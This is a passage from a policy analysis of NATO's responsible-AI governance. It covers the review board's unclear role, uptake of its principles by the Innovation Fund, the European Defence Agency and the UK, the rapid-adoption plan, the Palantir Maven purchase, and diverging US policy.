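The board probably produced the unpublished NATO version of the Pentagon's toolkit. Nobody outside NATO can tell what became of the certification standard. NATO does not appear to have published any guidance, annual report or count of assessments under the board's name.

The board's official standing is also unclear. NATO did not mention it in the published Revised AI Strategy of July 2024, but on its technology page of 30 November 2026 NATO still calls the board the "focal point" of its efforts to govern responsible AI, the same phrase it used in 2022.

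The same page names the Digital Policy Committee as the lead committee for AI. It mentions the board further down, in a paragraph on other communities and groups, alongside the Transatlantic Quantum Community. NATO gives that network's current chair, the number of member countries (24 Allies and six partners) and the size of its industry group (more than 270 members). The board gets one sentence on its role and one on its composition. The quantum network has more reason to advertise because it wants companies to join, but the page still doesn't describe anything the board has done.

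The committee most likely sets policy and the board advises on method, but NATO does not seem to have published how the two work together.

### Who uses the principles, and who uses the board's products

The six principles are used more widely than anything the board has made. The clearest example is the NATO Innovation Fund, a €1 billion venture capital fund that invests in start-ups for the Alliance. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) describes a framework with five headings: strategic alignment, how critical the technology is, leadership and governance, potential harm, and NATO's principles. The fund applies this framework before investing and reviews responsible use every year afterwards, which gives founders a financial reason to care about the principles.

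But the fund developed that framework itself. It promises to update the framework "in collaboration with NATO" and reproduces the board's aims in an appendix, but does not say that it uses any toolkit or standard from the board. It also gives no example of a company that it turned down, or that changed a design, because of the principles.

The European Defence Agency is an EU body that helps defence ministries work together. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) treats NATO's principles as one option among several, alongside frameworks from the OECD, the EU and international standards bodies. It adds that the board "develops practical Responsible AI toolkits", but does not identify one. The wording is so close to the board's mandate that it may come from there rather than from knowledge of a finished toolkit.

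The paper's working group included staff from Airbus, Thales and the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, the kind of people a NATO toolkit is meant for. One of the paper's recommendations is to develop an AI risk management framework for defence. This suggests that the group thought the need was still unmet, although it might have wanted an EU framework anyway because some EU countries are outside NATO.

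Britain has its own system for responsible military AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) relies on five British principles from 2022, a 2024 policy called JSP 936 and a British toolkit for assessing ethical risk. Seventeen parts of the defence establishment, from the Army to the Hydrographic Office, have each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. These officers submit annual statements, which they must support with auditable evidence. The ministry mentions neither NATO's principles nor the board, though it says its Defence AI Centre draws on "allied expertise" when writing guidance, which could include the board's work.

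None of this puts Britain in breach of NATO's strategy, which lets Allies meet the principles through national procedures. But it shows that a large Ally with its own staff and policies may need little from the board. Smaller Allies that would otherwise have to write a toolkit from scratch are more likely to use NATO's. No public source identifies one that has, though they might use it without announcing it.

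### The push for speed

Since 2025 NATO's leaders have put most of their public emphasis on getting technology into service faster. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) sets a target of 24 months from identifying a need to integrating a product into the armed forces. Market research should generally take three months, and testing and integration twelve. If those stages run one after the other, about nine months remain for everything else, including the contract. NATO restated the commitment at its Ankara summit in July 2026, and UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* reports that a NATO official called the target achievable.

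The plan calls for governments to accept "more acquisition and procedural risks". One sentence states that adoption will follow international law and the Principles of Responsible Use, but it includes no step for checking compliance and does not mention the board.

Under the plan, NATO will award "Innovation Badges" to products that have gone through testing and security vetting, as a seal of approval for buyers and investors. The badges would be an obvious place to require a completed responsible-AI assessment, but the plan doesn't include that condition.

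A short schedule can still leave time for the board's work. Twelve months is long enough to test a translation tool in every language its users need if somebody plans the tests at the start. But if an assessment has no deadline or owner, staff may neglect it in favour of tasks that have both.

### The Maven purchase

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir is a good test of whether the board has changed anything, because NATO bought the system for its own command and national sovereignty is therefore not an obstacle. The board's 2022 mandate requires leaders of NATO's own AI projects to assess themselves periodically against the principles.

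Maven is also a high-stakes system. It combines data from many sources and uses AI, including large language models, to help commanders with intelligence, targeting and planning. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, the programme's director, Colonel Arnel David, describes plans to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", linking the sensors that find targets to the weapons that strike them.

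The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalised the purchase of an AI military system from Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined the requirement. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that pace "insane by defence standards", since buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years.

NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) promises that commanders will be able to use AI "safely and securely", but does not mention the board, the principles or an assessment. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), which reports that the system reached that milestone on 22 June 2026, does not mention them either. No public record shows whether anyone assessed Maven against the principles.

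Other checks of the platform are on record. According to the Joint Warfare Centre, NATO tested it extensively for a year, including in exercises, and the NATO Security Accreditation Board cleared it to run on the classified network. Security accreditation is mainly about protecting information and networks. It would not normally establish how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, or whether an officer has time to question the result.

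Maven also shows how hard it is to define a periodic self-assessment. The platform can run different AI models, including those from Mistral and Meta, and NATO plans to add more. Users had built nearly 50 applications of their own when David spoke in 2026, and David expected hundreds of people to be building them by the end of the year. An assessment from spring 2025, if there was one, could not have covered an application that a staff officer wrote a year later. The published mandate does not specify whether each application counts as a project, or whether a new model triggers a new assessment.

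Determining whether the board altered a decision would require a record of the team's original plan, the assessment's findings and what the team then did differently. A completed form alone would not show this, and no such record is public for Maven or any other NATO project.

### Whether systems are safer or more lawful

NATO is testing products, and some of the tests are hard. It held its first campaign at a Latvian range for drones and counter-drone systems from 9 to 13 March 2026. The range is one of five pilot ranges under the Rapid Adoption Action Plan; the others cover cyber tools, communications, underwater systems and shallow waters. More than 90% of electronic warfare products failed in the range's first round of testing, according to UK Defence Journal's *Latvia drone range pushing NATO industry to meet reality*. Many companies had designed their products to counter commercial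 drones, but the testers flew heavily modified ones that hopped between unusual frequencies. NATO (2026) has scheduled a fifth campaign for 7 December.

Those failures are useful evidence about reliability, and a process check might have missed them. But NATO's account of the first campaign mentions neither the principles nor the board. The campaign also seems to have mainly tested whether products work, which is only part of what the principles require. In a hypothetical case, a jammer could bring down every drone on the range and still block an ambulance's radio two kilometres away, which the test would miss unless somebody had decided to measure it.

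To show that the board had made systems safer, NATO would need a way to measure them against the principles, along with results from before and after the board's work. Researchers were still developing the measurement method in 2026. The paper from NATO's Science and Technology Organization that McDermid describes relies on the URREF ontology, a structured set of definitions covering how well an automated system handles uncertain information. This could help with measuring reliability, for instance by distinguishing a program that is unsure from one that is confidently wrong. It seems less suited to measuring lawfulness, which often depends on what the commander knew and decided.

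In January 2026, the same organisation released a report on meaningful human control, written by a research group under its Human Factors and Medicine Panel. GovConExec describes the report as outlining methods for overseeing military AI. NATO is therefore also working on responsible AI outside the board, so a future system might improve for reasons unrelated to the board.

### Criticisms and replies

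Most criticisms of the board follow from its design. The most basic is that Allies can ignore it, to which the reply is that they are sovereign and that a common baseline has some value even when nobody enforces it. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* argues that the main risk is "unmanaged decoupling", in which NATO's and the EU's approaches to military AI diverge, and that a shared approach of "responsibility by design" could keep them aligned. But a baseline can do this only if the people meant to share it can read it, and the NATO toolkit is not public.

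Self-assessment draws on what a team knows but leaves it to judge its own work. The British arrangement suggests a compromise. Teams and their organisations still do most of the checking, but senior officers are accountable for the process, the evidence must be auditable, and a panel that includes academics, civil society and critics of the ministry challenges the policy. NATO could ask the same of its own agencies without asking any Ally to give up control.

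Security is a weaker reason to withhold a blank questionnaire, the names of the board's members or the number of assessments completed in a year than to withhold a targeting system's test results, which an enemy could use to find the system's weak points. The Pentagon put its own toolkit online and Britain published a frank account of its shortage of qualified staff, and neither had to reveal how a particular weapon performs.

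A more technical complaint is that there is no standard for bias mitigation. One of McDermid's examples is a voice system that fails to recognise women in the armed forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 men and 100 women use such a system. Version A recognises 96% of the men and 80% of the women (944 people in all). Developers rebalance the training data, and version B recognises 93% of the men and 92% of the women (929 in all). Version B is much fairer but slightly less accurate overall, and a buyer cannot tell from the bias principle which one to choose.

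No single limit on the gap in error rates between groups would suit every system, which is the best defence of not setting one. A gap that is tolerable in a dictation program may be unacceptable in one that identifies friendly troops by voice. But NATO could still require every team to report its error rates by group and name the person who accepted the gap. That would leave the judgment with the buyer while making it visible.

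### The change in American policy

The sovereignty argument works best when the Allies want roughly the same thing, but the International Centre for Defence and Security (2026) argues that their goals are diverging. It says the United States now prioritizes speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europeans focus on making military AI safe, transparent and accountable.

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, states in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

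The "responsible AI" section of the Pentagon's AI-acceleration strategy bans models with ideological "tuning" and requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier cannot forbid something the law permits. The department must bring all its existing AI guidance into line. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy omits the department's ethical principles but does not explicitly rescind its preference for meaningful human control. Commanders could therefore disagree about what still applies.

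The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, calls for faster adoption of AI and replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. But it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, orders standard methods for testing it, and holds commanders accountable for respecting privacy and civil liberties. Those demands overlap with NATO's principles on lawfulness, responsibility, reliability and governability. The memorandum has no equivalent of NATO's principle on explainability and traceability. It prohibits "ideological bias", whereas NATO's principle on bias covers unintended bias in applications and data.

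European leaders also endorsed the 24-month plan, so the transatlantic disagreement is less about speed than about whether certification is a safeguard or a blocker, and whether anything beyond the law should limit how armed forces use AI.

If the board works by consensus, as NATO committees do, the change could lead an American representative to limit its standards to what Washington already accepts. The standards would then probably include many requirements for testing but far fewer for explanation or bias. The change also weakens Johnson's case for allies accepting one another's assessments, which was based on their processes being aligned. A careful European review could easily take longer than the 30 days in which the Pentagon wants a new model in service.

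The toolkit's legal basis in the United States is uncertain as well. The June memorandum ordered that the directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days. If the new version no longer requires projects to show that they follow the Pentagon's AI principles, American teams will have less reason to keep the records an Ally would want to see. A European ministry buying an American system would then have to write its questions into the contract or run the tests itself.
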